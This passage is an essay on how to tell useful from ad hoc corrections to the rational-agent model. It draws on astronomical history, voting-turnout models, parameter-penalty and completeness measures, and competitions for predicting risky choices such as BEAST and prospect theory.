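Le Verrier used the same argument to propose both Neptune and Vulcan. It had worked for Uranus, and nobody in 1859 could have told from its form that it would fail for Mercury. Vulcan was a reasonable proposal because it gave astronomers something to look for besides the 43-arcsecond discrepancy it was meant to explain. The mistake was to keep believing in it through years of failed predictions.

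Clairaut and Hall each chose a number to remove one discrepancy, and each number caused problems as soon as someone applied it to another body. Einstein's formula had no adjustable number. For the Earth it gives an extra 3.8 arcseconds a century, while Hall's exponent would give about 10. Van der Waals had two numbers to set for each gas, but then had to use the same two at every temperature and pressure.

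Clairaut's case also shows that a theory may seem to fail because no one has correctly worked out what it implies. *Testing Big Bang Nucleosynthesis* adds that poor data can also make a theory seem to fail. After Neptune's discovery, astronomers searched for yet another planet to explain small discrepancies that seemed to remain in the outer planets' positions, but the discrepancies came from inaccurate measurements.

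### Which of them the corrections to the rational-agent model resemble

Different corrections to the rational-agent model resemble different historical episodes. Choices between money now and money later resemble Clairaut's problem with the Moon, because part of the apparent impatience came from applying the old model carelessly, without allowing for people's ability to borrow and save. But present bias also appears in choices about tedious work, so this mistake cannot explain all of it.

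The diminishing marginal utility of wealth could explain why people refuse small bets, but it gave absurd answers when Rabin applied it to large ones. Hall's change to the exponent in Newton's law of gravity failed in a similar way, because it fitted Mercury's orbit but not the Moon's.

Prospect theory and the β-δ model of present bias are most like van der Waals's equation, because they have the same general form in every application and a few constants to measure. But carbon dioxide has the same a and b in every laboratory, while estimates of the loss-aversion parameter λ vary widely between studies. A physicist can also use b to estimate the size of the molecules and check the result by other methods, whereas economists mostly estimate λ from the kind of choice it is supposed to explain.

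Fleig-Goldstein compares the search for mental limits with the discovery of Neptune. So far the search looks more like the stage before that discovery, in the summer of 1846, when Le Verrier had calculated the planet's position but nobody had found it. Icard's cost of mental effort, for example, has been calculated, but nobody has measured it separately. Traditional economists are in the same position when they use unmeasured transaction costs to explain behaviour that doesn't fit their model. If they look for those costs, don't find them and keep the explanation anyway, they are doing what some astronomers did when they kept believing in the planet Vulcan after searches had failed to find it.

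Save More Tomorrow is probably behavioural economics' closest parallel to the discovery of Neptune, where a patch to a theory led to a successful prediction. Thaler and Benartzi designed the savings plan to address procrastination, and saving rates rose as they had hoped. But the plan also spared people a cut in take-home pay, so its success does not show how much of the rise present bias explains.

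### Where the comparison breaks down

Collins and Kanazawa liken behavioural economics to Ptolemy's astronomy, but the historical evidence shows that Ptolemy's system was patched less. Astronomers left it almost alone for more than a thousand years, while economists and psychologists have added corrections to the rational-agent model steadily since the 1950s. The number of corrections is still a poor guide to whether a foundation is sound, because Ptolemy's system was wrong with hardly any patches.

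A bigger difference is that we know how the astronomical stories ended. Vulcan looks foolish because Einstein later explained Mercury's orbit without it. From 1859 to 1915, astronomers could not explain the discrepancy in that orbit, but they sensibly kept using Newton's law because no other theory predicted the planets' motions nearly as well. They still use it for most purposes. The rational-agent model has no agreed successor, so an economist today is in roughly the position of an astronomer in 1890. The critics may be right that the model's foundation is wrong, but no proposed replacement has done anything comparable to general relativity, which explained the anomaly and kept nearly all of Newton's successful predictions.

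Astronomers could also isolate what they did not understand. They had accounted for more than 99% of the movement of Mercury's perihelion and knew the remainder to within about one arcsecond. Nobody can do this for the worker who saves nothing, because her habits, her family, her fears about her job and the design of her pension plan all affect what she does, and no theory gives the size of each effect. When the model fails to predict how much she saves, the cause could be a wrong foundation, a missing influence or a bad measurement, and economists often cannot tell which.

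Finally, Mercury's perihelion moves by the same amount each century whatever astronomers believe about it, but people's behaviour changes with their experience and the rules they live under. Trading experience weakened the endowment effect in List's experiments, automatic enrolment raised membership of a pension plan, and the Phillips curve broke down once workers came to expect inflation.

A change in λ or β from one study to the next therefore need not mean that the theory is wrong, whereas a theory of gravity that needed a different mass for the Sun for each planet would be wrong. Economists can try to measure how λ and β vary with experience, stakes and institutions, as chemists measured how the behaviour of a gas varies with temperature. Their task is harder because a chemist can heat and cool the same gas repeatedly, while a person who has learned to trade cannot become a novice again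 for the next experiment.

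## How to tell a useful correction from an ad hoc one

Theorists proposed Neptune, Vulcan and loss aversion in each case because an existing theory had made a wrong prediction. A correction is ad hoc if it removes a known failure but has no independent support and makes no new prediction, not merely because a failure prompted it. Philosophers and economists have suggested several ways to detect ad hoc corrections, and voting is a good test case because the rational-agent model explains it badly.

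### Why anyone votes

Andrew Gelman, Nate Silver and Aaron Edlin estimated that the average American voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election. Suppose a woman would gain $10,000 if her candidate won. Her vote is worth $10,000 / 60,000,000 to her, or about a sixtieth of a cent. By this calculation, she should stay at home if voting takes even a few minutes, yet about 131 million Americans voted that year.

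Anthony Downs described this problem in 1957. In 1968, William Riker and Peter Ordeshook proposed that a person votes if

P × B − C + D > 0,

where P is the chance that her vote decides the election, B is her benefit if her side wins, C is the cost of voting and D is the satisfaction of doing her duty as a citizen. If D is worth $10 to her, she votes whenever voting costs her less than $10, however small P is.

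Edlin, Gelman and Noah Kaplan changed B instead. In their 2007 model a voter also cares a little about other people, so that

B = own benefit + w × N × b,

where N is the number of people the result affects, b is the benefit to each and w is the weight she gives to a stranger's dollar compared with her own. If she expects her candidate to make 300 million people $50 better off each, and w is 0.1, the benefit to others counts as $1.5 billion to her. A 1 in 60 million chance of bringing that about is worth $25.

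Either correction can explain why people vote, but they lead to different predictions about what happens when P changes. Gelman and his co-authors put the chance that a single vote would decide the 2008 election at about 1 in 10 million in the most closely fought states. In an election in a city of 300,000 people, P might be 1 in 60,000.

| Election | Own benefit only | With duty | With concern for others |
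|---|---|---|---|
| National, average state | 0.02 cents | 0.02 cents + D | $25 |
| National, close state | 0.1 cents | 0.1 cents + D | $150 |
| City of 300,000 | 17 cents | 17 cents + D | $25 |

Closeness hardly matters if the model adds a duty term, because D is the same in every row. If the model instead adds concern for others, voting becomes much more valuable in a close race. The size of the electorate makes little difference in that version, because a smaller electorate raises P but reduces the number of people who benefit.

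### New predictions

Karl Popper held that a theorist may add an assumption to save a theory only if the addition makes the theory easier to refute. The duty term, D, does badly by this standard. If 60% of people vote, D must exceed the cost of voting for about 60% of people, and the same reasoning fits any other turnout, so no turnout could prove the model wrong. Concern for others does better, since it implies that people who think a race is close should be more likely to vote.

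Riker and Ordeshook looked for independent evidence by using survey questions about duty, such as whether voting matters when one's party has no chance. They found that people with a stronger sense of duty voted more often. This is weak evidence, because people who vote out of habit may also say afterwards that voting is a duty.

Popper's rule is harder to apply than it looks. His own example of an ad hoc assumption was George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz's proposal that objects shrink slightly in the direction they move. They proposed this to explain why an 1887 experiment had failed to detect the Earth's motion through space. In 1959 the philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that the proposal had a further consequence. If an apparatus had arms of unequal length, shrinking alone would not hide changes in the Earth's speed. Roy Kennedy and Edward Thorndike had looked for this effect in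 1932 and found nothing, so the proposal was testable and, by itself, false. Popper conceded the point. A correction can easily seem ad hoc only because nobody has worked out its consequences.

Imre Lakatos argued in 1970 that philosophers should judge a series of theories instead of a single correction. He called such a series a research programme and divided it into a hard core, which its supporters refuse to give up, and a protective belt of other assumptions, which they change when predictions fail. In the rational-agent model, the core might be that people choose what best serves their objectives given their beliefs, while assumptions about what people want and know would belong to the belt. A programme is progressive if its changes lead to new predictions and some of them succeed. It is degenerating if its supporters only adjust it to fit facts they already have.

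One problem is deciding which facts count as new. Astronomers had known about the drift of Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein explained it, yet the drift was excellent evidence for his theory. Elie Zahar, a student of Lakatos, therefore proposed in 1973 that a fact is new to a theory if the theorist did not use it to build the theory. This test is sensible, but it can be hard to apply when theorists already know many of the results, as Fehr and Schmidt did when they set the parameters of their inequality model.

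Lakatos also set no time limit for a programme to recover. He admired William Prout's 1815 idea that the atomic weight of every element is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's weight is about 35.5, and for most of a century Prout's supporters could only blame impure samples. Then physicists discovered that about three quarters of chlorine atoms have a weight of 35 and the rest have a weight of 37. Paul Feyerabend objected that if a degenerating programme can always recover, Lakatos's standard never requires anyone to abandon one. Lakatos more or less accepted this, and said only that supporters should keep an honest public record of how the programme is doing.

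### What happens when a race looks close

Alan Gerber, Mitchell Hoffman, John Morgan and Collin Raymond tested whether expecting a close race makes people more likely to vote, in experiments published in 2020. Before elections for US state governors in 2010, they showed some people a poll that suggested a close race and others a poll that did not. The polls changed people's beliefs about how close the race would be, but not how likely they were to vote. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little effect.

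The participants greatly overestimated the chance of a very close result. Such beliefs could make voting self-interested, since a woman with $10,000 at stake who thinks she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding the election would expect her vote to be worth $10 to her. If these beliefs were why people voted, changing them should have changed turnout.

Evidence from Switzerland suggests the opposite. Leonardo Bursztyn, Davide Cantoni and three colleagues compared the release dates of national referendum polls with daily counts of postal votes in Geneva. Turnout rose immediately after a close poll came out, and across the country close polls affected turnout most where newspapers covered them most.

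The American experiments are the better test of how individuals weigh the decision to vote, because they changed what particular people believed without changing their surroundings. A Swiss poll reached everyone at once, so it may have persuaded voters that their votes counted for more, as the explanation based on concern for others implies, but it may also have started arguments at work and led friends to press each other to vote. On balance, I think the evidence counts against the idea that most voters weigh the chance that their vote will decide the outcome, whether for their own sake or for other people's.

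This supports the duty term less than it might seem to, since the term predicted no effect of closeness only because it made so few predictions. An experiment with letters to voters before a 2006 election in Michigan supports it better. Gerber, Donald Green and Christopher Larimer reported in 2008 that 29.7% of people who received no letter voted, compared with 31.5% of those whose letter reminded them of their duty. Turnout was 37.8% among those whose letter showed which of their neighbours had voted before and promised an updated list after the election.

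A theorist could have used these results to replace D with something more specific, such as a wish to avoid the neighbours' disapproval. That version could be proved wrong, because it predicts that turnout will rise when other people can find out who voted and fall when they can't. It would also make D mostly a concern about what other people think, rather than the private satisfaction that Riker and Ordeshook described.

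### Green and Shapiro's criticism

In *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994), Green and Ian Shapiro had made the more general complaint that political scientists who used the model usually started from a known fact and then designed a version of it that would produce that fact. To explain why people vote despite the tiny chance of changing the result, theorists added a sense of duty or some other benefit that nobody could observe directly. Others said that the theory did not apply to voting because the stakes were too low. Green and Shapiro objected that theorists chose this limit after seeing where the theory failed.

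Bernard Grofman and others replied that critics were asking the wrong question, because the model can predict what makes turnout rise or fall even if it can't explain why turnout is 60% instead of zero. It predicts, for example, that fewer people will vote when voting is harder. Brad Gomez and colleagues found in 2007 that each extra inch of rain on the day of a US presidential election reduced turnout by a little under one percentage point.

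This reply resembles the defence of demand curves. It is fair as far as it goes, but it has the same weakness, since nearly any theory of voting implies that some people will stay in when it rains. The prediction is also not always accurate. Postal voting made voting much easier in Swiss cantons, but Patricia Funk found in a 2010 study that its average effect on turnout was small. Turnout did worst where more people lived in small communities. She suggested that people there had gone to the polls partly to be seen by their neighbours, and that postal voting removed this reason to vote. The Michigan letters support the same explanation.

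A limit on where a theory applies is ad hoc only if theorists choose it to exclude the cases where the theory failed. For example, a rule that the rational-agent model works when a decision is important and people can learn from the results would be useful, provided someone stated the rule first and then tested it on new cases.

### Why a close fit proves little

A theorist can fit any turnout by choosing a separate value of D, the satisfaction of voting itself, for every voter. Norwood Russell Hanson showed in 1960 that an astronomer can likewise fit any planetary path by using enough epicycles.

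A deferent and two epicycles can move a planet along a square path with rounded corners. The deferent has a radius of 225 units, and its moving point goes around once a year. That point carries an epicycle with a radius of 25, which turns the opposite way three times a year. The first epicycle carries a second with a radius of 9, which turns in the deferent's direction five times a year. At four points of the year all three radii point the same way, and the planet is 225 + 25 + 9 = 259 units from the centre. Halfway between those points, the radii of both epicycles point inward, and the distance is 225 − 25 − 9 = 191 units. The corners are therefore 1.36 times as far from the centre as the middles of the sides, compared with 1.41 times in a perfect square. Further epicycles make the corners sharper.

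An astronomer using epicycles could have fitted a square orbit, which no planet has, about as easily as a real one, so fitting a real orbit proves little. This objection applies more to the method than to Ptolemy's own use of it, because he hardly used the freedom that Hanson described.

### Charging for parameters

One response is to let theorists add as many parameters as they like, provided each one improves the model's fit to the data enough to outweigh a penalty for the added complexity. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober proposed this in 1994, using a result by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike.

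Suppose people's answers to a question vary around a true average with a variance of 1. An economist estimates that average with the mean of 20 answers. The squared errors of those answers add up to 20, on average, when measured from the true average, but only 19 when measured from her estimate, because she fitted it to those answers. When she uses the estimate to predict 20 new answers, the squared errors add up to 21, on average. Estimating this one number therefore makes her model's total squared error 2 units lower on the old data than on the new data.

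Statisticians usually measure fit by the log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the observed data. In this example, 2 units of squared error are equal to 1 unit of log-likelihood. Akaike proved that this holds approximately for a wide range of models, so a good estimate of how well a model will predict each new observation is

(log L − k) / N,

where L is the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting version of the model, k is the number of fitted parameters and N is the number of observations.

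Suppose a model with two parameters has a log-likelihood of −60 and a model with four has −58.5. Subtracting the number of parameters gives scores of −62 and −62.5, before dividing by N. The four-parameter model fits better, but the simpler one should predict slightly better. Forster and Sober used this method to restate Lakatos's idea that a programme degenerates, which on their account happens when its supporters add parameters that improve the fit by too little. They also used it to explain the appeal of Copernicus's system, in which one orbit of the Earth explains motions that Ptolemy had to model separately for each planet.

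The formula penalises every parameter equally, although some give a model far more freedom than others. *Theory as Data Compression* (Cueva, 2026) compares two theories of how people value gambles, each with two parameters. In the first, a version of expected utility theory, both parameters control how quickly extra money loses value. In the second, Menahem Yaari's dual theory, people value every extra dollar equally but distort probabilities, and one parameter sets the shape of the distortion while the other sets its overall level. The two parameters in expected utility theory therefore overlap much more in what they do.

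Cueva simulated answers from people who followed either expected utility theory or the dual theory, then checked how often Akaike's formula selected the right one. It did so more than 99% of the time when the dual theory was true, but only 48% of the time when expected utility theory was true, because the dual theory could fit the random noise in the answers.

His alternative penalizes a model for all the data it could have fitted. For each possible set of data, it finds the highest probability that any version of the model gives to that data. It then adds up these probabilities and takes the logarithm of the sum. The result is the model's complexity, which replaces k in the formula.

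The duty term, D, shows how this works. Suppose one theory gives a man a probability of 0.9 of voting and 0.1 of staying at home. These sum to 1, so the theory's complexity is ln(1) = 0. In a second theory, the theorist can set D high or low after seeing what the man does, and so can give 0.9 to either outcome. The sum is now 1.8, and the complexity is ln(1.8) = 0.59. If the man votes, both theories have a log-likelihood of ln(0.9) = −0.11. Subtracting the complexity leaves the first theory's score unchanged but lowers the second's to ln(0.5) = −0.69, the same as a theory that gives each outcome a probability of 0.5.

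In the simulations, this method gave expected utility theory a complexity of 1.88 and the dual theory 5.12, and it picked the true theory 99% of the time in both cases. Cueva also applied it to volunteers' valuations of gambles from an earlier experiment, where it favoured fairly simple models of probability weighting over fuller versions of prospect theory.

Even a good measure of simplicity doesn't explain why simpler theories should be closer to the truth. The philosopher John Norton argues in *Simplicity as a Surrogate* that there is no general reason why they should be. Someone who finds one line of bird tracks on a beach will conclude that a single bird made it, not two one-legged birds hopping in step. The single bird is also the simpler explanation. But if the sand is covered with tracks, hardly anyone would believe the simplest explanation, that a single bird made them all. In both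 cases people rely on what they know about birds, such as that one-legged birds are rare and flocks are common.

Norton's argument applies to attempts to trace many biases to one cause, such as the effort of thinking. A single cause is simpler than a list of separate corrections, but whether it is more probable depends on facts about the mind. If the brain handles money, delay and fairness with different machinery, a list may be more accurate. Akaike's penalty only allows for the fact that fitted parameters partly fit noise, so it doesn't assume that the world is simple. The penalty per answer becomes very small when there is a lot of data. With 9,000 answers, another parameter is worth adding if it improves the log-likelihood by more than about 0.0001 per answer.

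### Patterns in the errors

Aris Spanos, an econometrician, argued in 2007 that this whole approach relies too much on the size of a model's errors and too little on whether they form a pattern. A model that captures everything systematic in the data should leave errors that look random, so a pattern in the errors means the model has missed something, even if the errors are small. He compared models of the motion of Mars based on Kepler's ellipse and on Ptolemy's circles. Both fitted closely, but only the errors from Kepler's model looked random.

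The simple pendulum formula, for example, always underestimates the period, and its error grows roughly with the square of the angle of swing, from about 0.2% at 10 degrees to 3.1% at 40. A physicist who knew no theory could guess from this pattern what kind of correction to add.

The errors of expected utility theory also follow a pattern. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) gives the example of a gamble with a 95% chance of 20 Swiss francs and a 5% chance of nothing. It pays 19 francs on average, but 179 people in Zurich valued it at an average of 15.16. If the utility of z francs is z^α, expected utility theory can match that figure with α = 0.185. But the same α makes a 10% chance of 20 francs worth less than a hundredth of a centime, while people tend to value such chances at more than their average payout of 2 francs. An α that removes the error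 for likely gains makes it worse for unlikely ones, which is a good reason to think the theory needs a different kind of term.

Spanos's test depends on accurate data. Errors of 8 arcminutes made Kepler give up circles, but he could trust those errors only because Tycho's measurements were so good. If the measurements had been accurate only to 10 arcminutes, he might have found nothing wrong. Economists often have the same problem, since people give different answers to the same question on different days.

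A model can also pass the test without explaining anything. Suppose an economist predicts how much a person will value each gamble by looking up, in a table, the average value other people gave it. Her errors will show no pattern from one gamble to the next, but she won't be able to make a prediction for a gamble that is not in the table.

### Completeness and restrictiveness

Such a table is still useful as a benchmark. Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*, use one to estimate how well anybody could predict from the facts available. They then define a model's completeness as

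(E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_best),

where each E is the average squared error on answers that the researchers did not use to fit the model. E_naive comes from a crude rule and E_best from the table. A completeness of 0 means that the model does no better than the crude rule, and 1 means that it captures all the predictable variation.

The data were 8,906 valuations of 50 gambles by 179 students in Zurich. The crude rule was that people value a gamble at its average payout.

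| Model | Error | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Average payout | 103.81 | 0% |
| Expected utility | 99.67 | 11% |
| Prospect theory | 67.38 | 95% |
| Table of averages | 65.58 | 100% |

Most of the remaining error comes from differences between people who saw the same gamble, which is why 67 still looks poor next to 104. No theory that uses only the prizes and probabilities could remove that part of the error. For these gambles, such a theory could add almost nothing to prospect theory.

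Fudenberg and colleagues pointed out that they could not tell whether prospect theory did so well because it was right or because it could fit almost anything. Fudenberg, Gao and Liang (2020), in *How Flexible is that Functional Form?*, therefore tested it on nonsense. They had a computer make up 100 sets of valuations for the 25 gambles that involved only gains. The numbers were random, except that each had to lie between the gamble's two prizes and a clearly better gamble could not have a lower value than a worse one. For each made-up set f, they found the version of the model that came closest to it and calculated

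distance from f to the model / distance from f to the crude rule.

The average of this ratio is the model's restrictiveness. It is near 0 if the model can fit nearly anything and near 1 if the model fits made-up data no better than the crude rule does. An earlier measure, proposed by Reinhard Selten in 1991, counts only the share of possible data sets that a model fits perfectly. A model that fits almost every data set closely but few exactly would look strict by that measure, although it rules out almost nothing.

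The version of prospect theory in this test has one parameter for how quickly extra money loses value and two for the decision weights. The last column below shows how much better the model fits the real data than it fits random numbers. It is restrictiveness minus the share of predictable variation that the model misses in the real data.

| Free parameters | Completeness | Restrictiveness | Difference |
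|---|---|---|---|
| Value of money and both weighting parameters | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.24 |
| Both weighting parameters | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| Value of money and one weighting parameter | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Value of money only (expected utility) | 0.18 | 0.81 | −0.01 |

Prospect theory removed 71% of the crude rule's error on random data, so its 95% on real data is less impressive than it first appears. But it fits people better than noise, while expected utility theory fits the two about equally badly. The model with decision weights alone has the best trade-off between completeness and restrictiveness in the table. Letting the value of each further franc fall as well adds 0.04 to completeness but takes 0.20 off restrictiveness. For these gambles at least, this older part of the theory, which goes back to Daniel Bernoulli, looks more like an ad hoc correction than the decision weights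 do.

Behavioural models are not always this flexible. Fudenberg and colleagues also studied how people play unfamiliar games, and found that a simple model, in which each player responds with some error to an opponent who moves at random, predicted real play well but fitted few of the made-up patterns. The journal version of *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2026) reports that economists have since applied the measure to other models, including models of inequality aversion in bargaining.

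These scores depend on choices the researcher makes. Prospect theory's restrictiveness ranged from 0.17 to 0.41 with small changes in how the computer generated the random valuations, and it was 0.50 on gambles with three prizes. When Einsiedler used the midpoint between the two prizes as the crude rule, instead of the average payout, expected utility theory's completeness rose to 0.62, largely because the midpoint is a much worse guess. There is also no agreed way to weigh the two measures against each other. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) notes that a model can be ruled out if another beats it on both, but that models that do better on one usually do worse on the other.

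### Fixing the numbers beforehand

Completeness and restrictiveness, as defined so far, let the researcher choose the best parameters after seeing the data. Binmore and Shaked had asked supporters of inequality aversion to fix their parameters first, and Einsiedler did this for theories of risk. She drew parameter values at random from plausible ranges taken from earlier research, and measured how well the resulting predictions matched the Zurich valuations of gains.

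| Theory | Completeness, fitted | Completeness, values from earlier research | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 0.97 | 0.64 | 66% |
| Expected utility | 0.62 | 0.52 | 85% |
| Disappointment aversion | 0.63 | 0.02 | 3% |

In the theory of disappointment aversion, people give less weight to the better prize because they dread missing it. When researchers fit its parameters to the data, the theory does about as well as expected utility theory. But with parameter values from earlier research, it does no better than guessing the midpoint, a weakness that fit alone would not reveal.

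Prospect theory loses a third of its completeness but still predicts best because of what economists have learned about its parameters. When Einsiedler drew the parameters evenly from everything the formula allows, the predictions were much worse than the midpoint, with a completeness of −0.50. The formula rules out a great deal only when combined with the usual parameter values. A correction can therefore start out nearly ad hoc and become less so as researchers measure its parameters and commit to the results.

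This test was fairly easy to pass, because the earlier research included the Zurich study, though only as one of 166 papers, and the gambles were of a kind economists have used for decades. The values from earlier research also fit gains better than losses.

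## Which models predict human choices best

Prospect theory had also done worse with parameters fixed in advance in a 2006 test by Eduard Brandstätter, Gigerenzer and Ralph Hertwig. According to Berg and Gigerenzer, the test used 100 pairs of simple gambles and measured how often each theory predicted the gamble that most people chose. Prospect theory was right 99% of the time with parameters fitted to these data, but 75% of the time with the values that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992. The priority heuristic, which has no adjustable parameters, was right 85% of the time.

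### Retesting the priority heuristic

In 2008 Michael Birnbaum objected to judging prospect theory by parameters that had not been fitted to the data in question. When he fitted them, the theory did as well as the heuristic on two of the data sets that Brandstätter and his colleagues had used and better on the other three. But comparing fit favours prospect theory, because it has more parameters.

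Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning*, compared theories more fairly. They fitted several theories to people's choices in 182 problems, then used them to predict the percentage of people who would choose each option in 48 new ones. The middle column gives each theory's average squared error. For example, if 70% of people choose an option and a theory predicts 60%, the squared error is 0.1² = 0.01. For the last column, the researchers gave the theory's predictions and a description of each problem to a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the outputs of many decision trees.

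| Theory | Error on its own | Error with a random forest |
|---|---|---|
| BEAST | 0.0100 | 0.0092 |
| Prospect theory with noise | 0.0198 | 0.0190 |
| Decision by sampling | 0.0434 | 0.0311 |
| Prospect theory without noise | 0.1406 | 0.0232 |
| Priority heuristic | 0.2378 | 0.0375 |

(In decision by sampling, people judge an amount by comparing it with other amounts they remember.)

The heuristic's score looks very poor, since predicting an even split every time would give an error of at most 0.25. The score is partly due to the heuristic predicting that everyone will choose the same option. If 60% of people choose an option, predicting 100% gives an error of 0.16, even though the heuristic has picked the more popular option. But prospect theory without noise also makes all-or-nothing predictions, and it did much better. The heuristic also came last when its predictions were given to a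 random forest, which largely removes this disadvantage because it can learn to turn a yes-or-no prediction into a percentage.

The heuristic's early success therefore seems to have depended on the choice of gambles and on a measure that considered only which gamble most people chose. Its 2006 win still shows that a 99% fit is weak evidence for a model, but not that people choose between gambles the way the heuristic describes.

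### How BEAST works

BEAST (Best Estimate and Sampling Tools) had about half the error of the best version of prospect theory in that contest. Ido Erev and colleagues developed it for a competition in 2015. It assumes that people half doubt what an experimenter tells them about the odds and rely on whatever worked in situations that seem similar, whereas most theories of risky choice assume that people believe the experimenter.

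A person compares two options, A and B, by their expected values (EV) and by a few outcomes that she imagines. If S is the average of the imagined outcomes, she chooses A when

(EV_A − EV_B) + (S_A − S_B) + e > 0,

where e is random noise. Agassi and Plonsky (2024), in *Beyond analytic bounds*, describe four ways in which she may imagine an outcome:

- She draws it according to the stated probabilities.
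- She ignores the probabilities and treats every possible outcome as equally likely.
- She imagines the worst outcome, under conditions similar to those in the priority heuristic.
- She notices only whether the outcome is a gain, a loss or neither.

Suppose A is a sure $3 and B is a 10% chance of $32. B's expected value is $3.20, so the first bracket favours B by 20 cents. If the person imagines two outcomes of B using the stated probabilities, there is an 81% chance that neither is the $32. In that case S_A − S_B is 3, and without noise she takes the sure $3. If she ignores the probabilities, there is a 75% chance that at least one of the two is the $32, in which case she takes the gamble. The same procedure can therefore make people neglect a rare prize or give it too much weight. To predict a group's choices, researchers simulate 4,000 people who differ in, for example, how many outcomes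 they imagine and how noisy their choices are, according to *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making*.

Each time the person imagines an outcome for gamble A, she also imagines one for gamble B, and she assumes that luck is similarly good or bad for both. The comparison works like anticipated regret, because the value of a gamble depends on what she might have had instead, whereas in prospect theory each gamble's value is independent of the other.

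BEAST departs from the usual approach in most respects, as its supporters say, but its first term is the expected value of each option, which is the oldest version of the rational-agent model for gambles. The original BEAST therefore looks like that model plus a large correction for how people sample their memories, rather than a model built on a new foundation. Agassi and Plonsky later removed the expected-value term in a version called AdaBEAST, where people can still come close to maximising expected value, but only by imagining many outcomes with the stated probabilities.

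### The prediction competitions

In the 2015 competition, researchers tried to predict choices that nobody had yet published. The problems covered 14 well-known biases, including those that Kahneman and Tversky had built prospect theory to explain. *On the Cost of Conforming to Reviewers' Expectations* (Erev, Tarabeih and Barkan, 2026) reports that entrants who refined prospect theory's assumptions with machine learning did not succeed, and that all the best models used BEAST's assumptions. *Behavior-Based Machine-Learning* (Noti, Levi and colleagues, 2016) describes a hybrid that combined a learning algorithm with BEAST's psychological ingredients. It beat every other entry that relied on machine learning.

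A second competition followed in 2018, with 210 problems for building models and 60 for testing them. In some problems people did not know the odds, and they also made repeated choices and saw the results. Entrants submitted twenty models by the deadline. The organisers released the test data only afterwards, so no one could adjust a model to fit them.

The organisers scored each model by its equivalent number of observations, which is the number of people a researcher would have to watch before their average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the model did. For example, if individual choices have a variance of 0.15, the average choice of n people has an expected squared error of 0.15/n. With 15 people this is 0.01, so a model with the same error scores about 15.

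The winner, which combined BEAST with machine learning, scored 23.7. A purely psychological model based on BEAST came second with 22.7, and the only entry that used no behavioural theory came sixteenth with 15.2. The gap between first and second means little, since 14 of the entries did not do significantly worse than the winner. The larger gap between the top two and sixteenth place is better evidence that theory helps when there are only 210 problems to learn from. It is weaker evidence that BEAST is the right theory, because the organisers had published BEAST and a hybrid based on it as starting points, and many entrants built on them.

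BEAST's accuracy has also raised suspicion. In *Over-precise predictions cannot identify good choice models*, Srivastava and Sifar (2022) find it surprising that a model can explain more than 90% of the variance in risky choices when those choices are partly random. Averaging across people helps explain this. If each of 100 people has a 70% chance of choosing an option, a perfect model's expected squared error is 0.21 for one person's choice but only 0.0021 for the group's average. A model can therefore score highly when predicting groups, but an adviser can infer little from that score about how well it would predict one client.

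### Where prospect theory does better

In 2022 Lisheng He, Pantelis Analytis and Sudeep Bhatia compared 58 theories of risky choice on 19 datasets, and a version of prospect theory performed best. They left out BEAST because its predictions come from simulations, which makes it hard to fit by the usual methods.

Agassi and Plonsky repeated the comparison with BEAST and AdaBEAST included. They dropped three data sets because the records did not match the original experiment. They dropped a fourth because participants had answered many questions twice, so some of the test answers were also in the training data. On the rest, prospect theory was still best at predicting new choices by people whose earlier choices were in the training data. The original BEAST did poorly on problems with only gains. AdaBEAST came tenth on those problems and fifth on problems that mixed gains and losses.

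BEAST did better at predicting people whose choices the models had not seen. On problems with gains and losses, both versions finished in the top three, and their errors did not differ significantly from prospect theory's. AdaBEAST also beat all 58 theories on the only two data sets in which the experimenters picked every problem at random. But one of these came from the paper that introduced BEAST, so it was not an entirely independent test.

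Experimenters often design problems to reveal a particular effect, and several of the data sets on which BEAST failed consist of such problems. A theory that predicts these data sets best may describe those effects well without predicting ordinary choices well. Random gambles are not ordinary choices either, and nobody has a random sample of the decisions people face in life, so neither kind of test can settle which theory predicts those decisions best.

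The comparison weakens one argument for prospect theory. He and his colleagues had found that in all the best theories, people transform both money and probabilities, and concluded that these transformations were key to predicting well, but AdaBEAST predicts nearly as well without either.

### Neural networks that search for theories

In 2021 Joshua Peterson and colleagues reported in *Science* on a much larger data set, with choices in about ten thousand problems. They used neural networks to search for the best form of each theory. For expected utility, the network could fit almost any curve relating money to utility. For prospect theory, it could also fit the curve relating probabilities to decision weights. This let them test each theory's structure without assuming a particular formula for its curves.

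*Computational Scientific Discovery in Psychology* recounts that even with the best curves, the standard theories left much of the variation in choices unexplained. The researchers predicted choices better with a mixture of theories in which how people treat money and probabilities depends on features of the problem, such as its largest and smallest prizes and how much the outcomes vary.

This result partly supports both defenders and critics of the rational-agent model. In the mixture, people still weight outcomes and add them up, so it belongs to what Berg and Gigerenzer call the repair programme. It also predicted choices well on problems that were not used to train the network, which an arbitrary fix would not do. But no single set of curves was enough, and a person whose way of valuing money changes from one pair of gambles to the next is very unlike an agent with stable objectives.

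The data may exaggerate the change. *Modelling dataset bias in machine-learned theories of economic decision-making* compares these online choices with laboratory choices. In some problems one gamble was plainly better, because it gave at least as good a chance of reaching every amount of money and a better chance of reaching some. Online participants split closer to 50-50 on these problems than laboratory participants did. After the researchers added noise to a network trained on laboratory choices, it predicted the online choices better than any other model not trained on the online data. A network trained on a large sample of inattentive people can therefore learn patterns caused by inattention, which researchers could mistake for a theory of risk.

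Behavioural theory remains useful even with large data sets, at least for predicting choices between gambles described in numbers. In *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning*, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) combined BEAST with gradient boosting, a method that adds many small decision trees, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. The hybrid, BEAST-GB, predicted choices better than both dozens of behavioural models and neural networks trained on extensive data. In new experimental settings, it also predicted better than extrapolating directly from the choices people had made in other settings.

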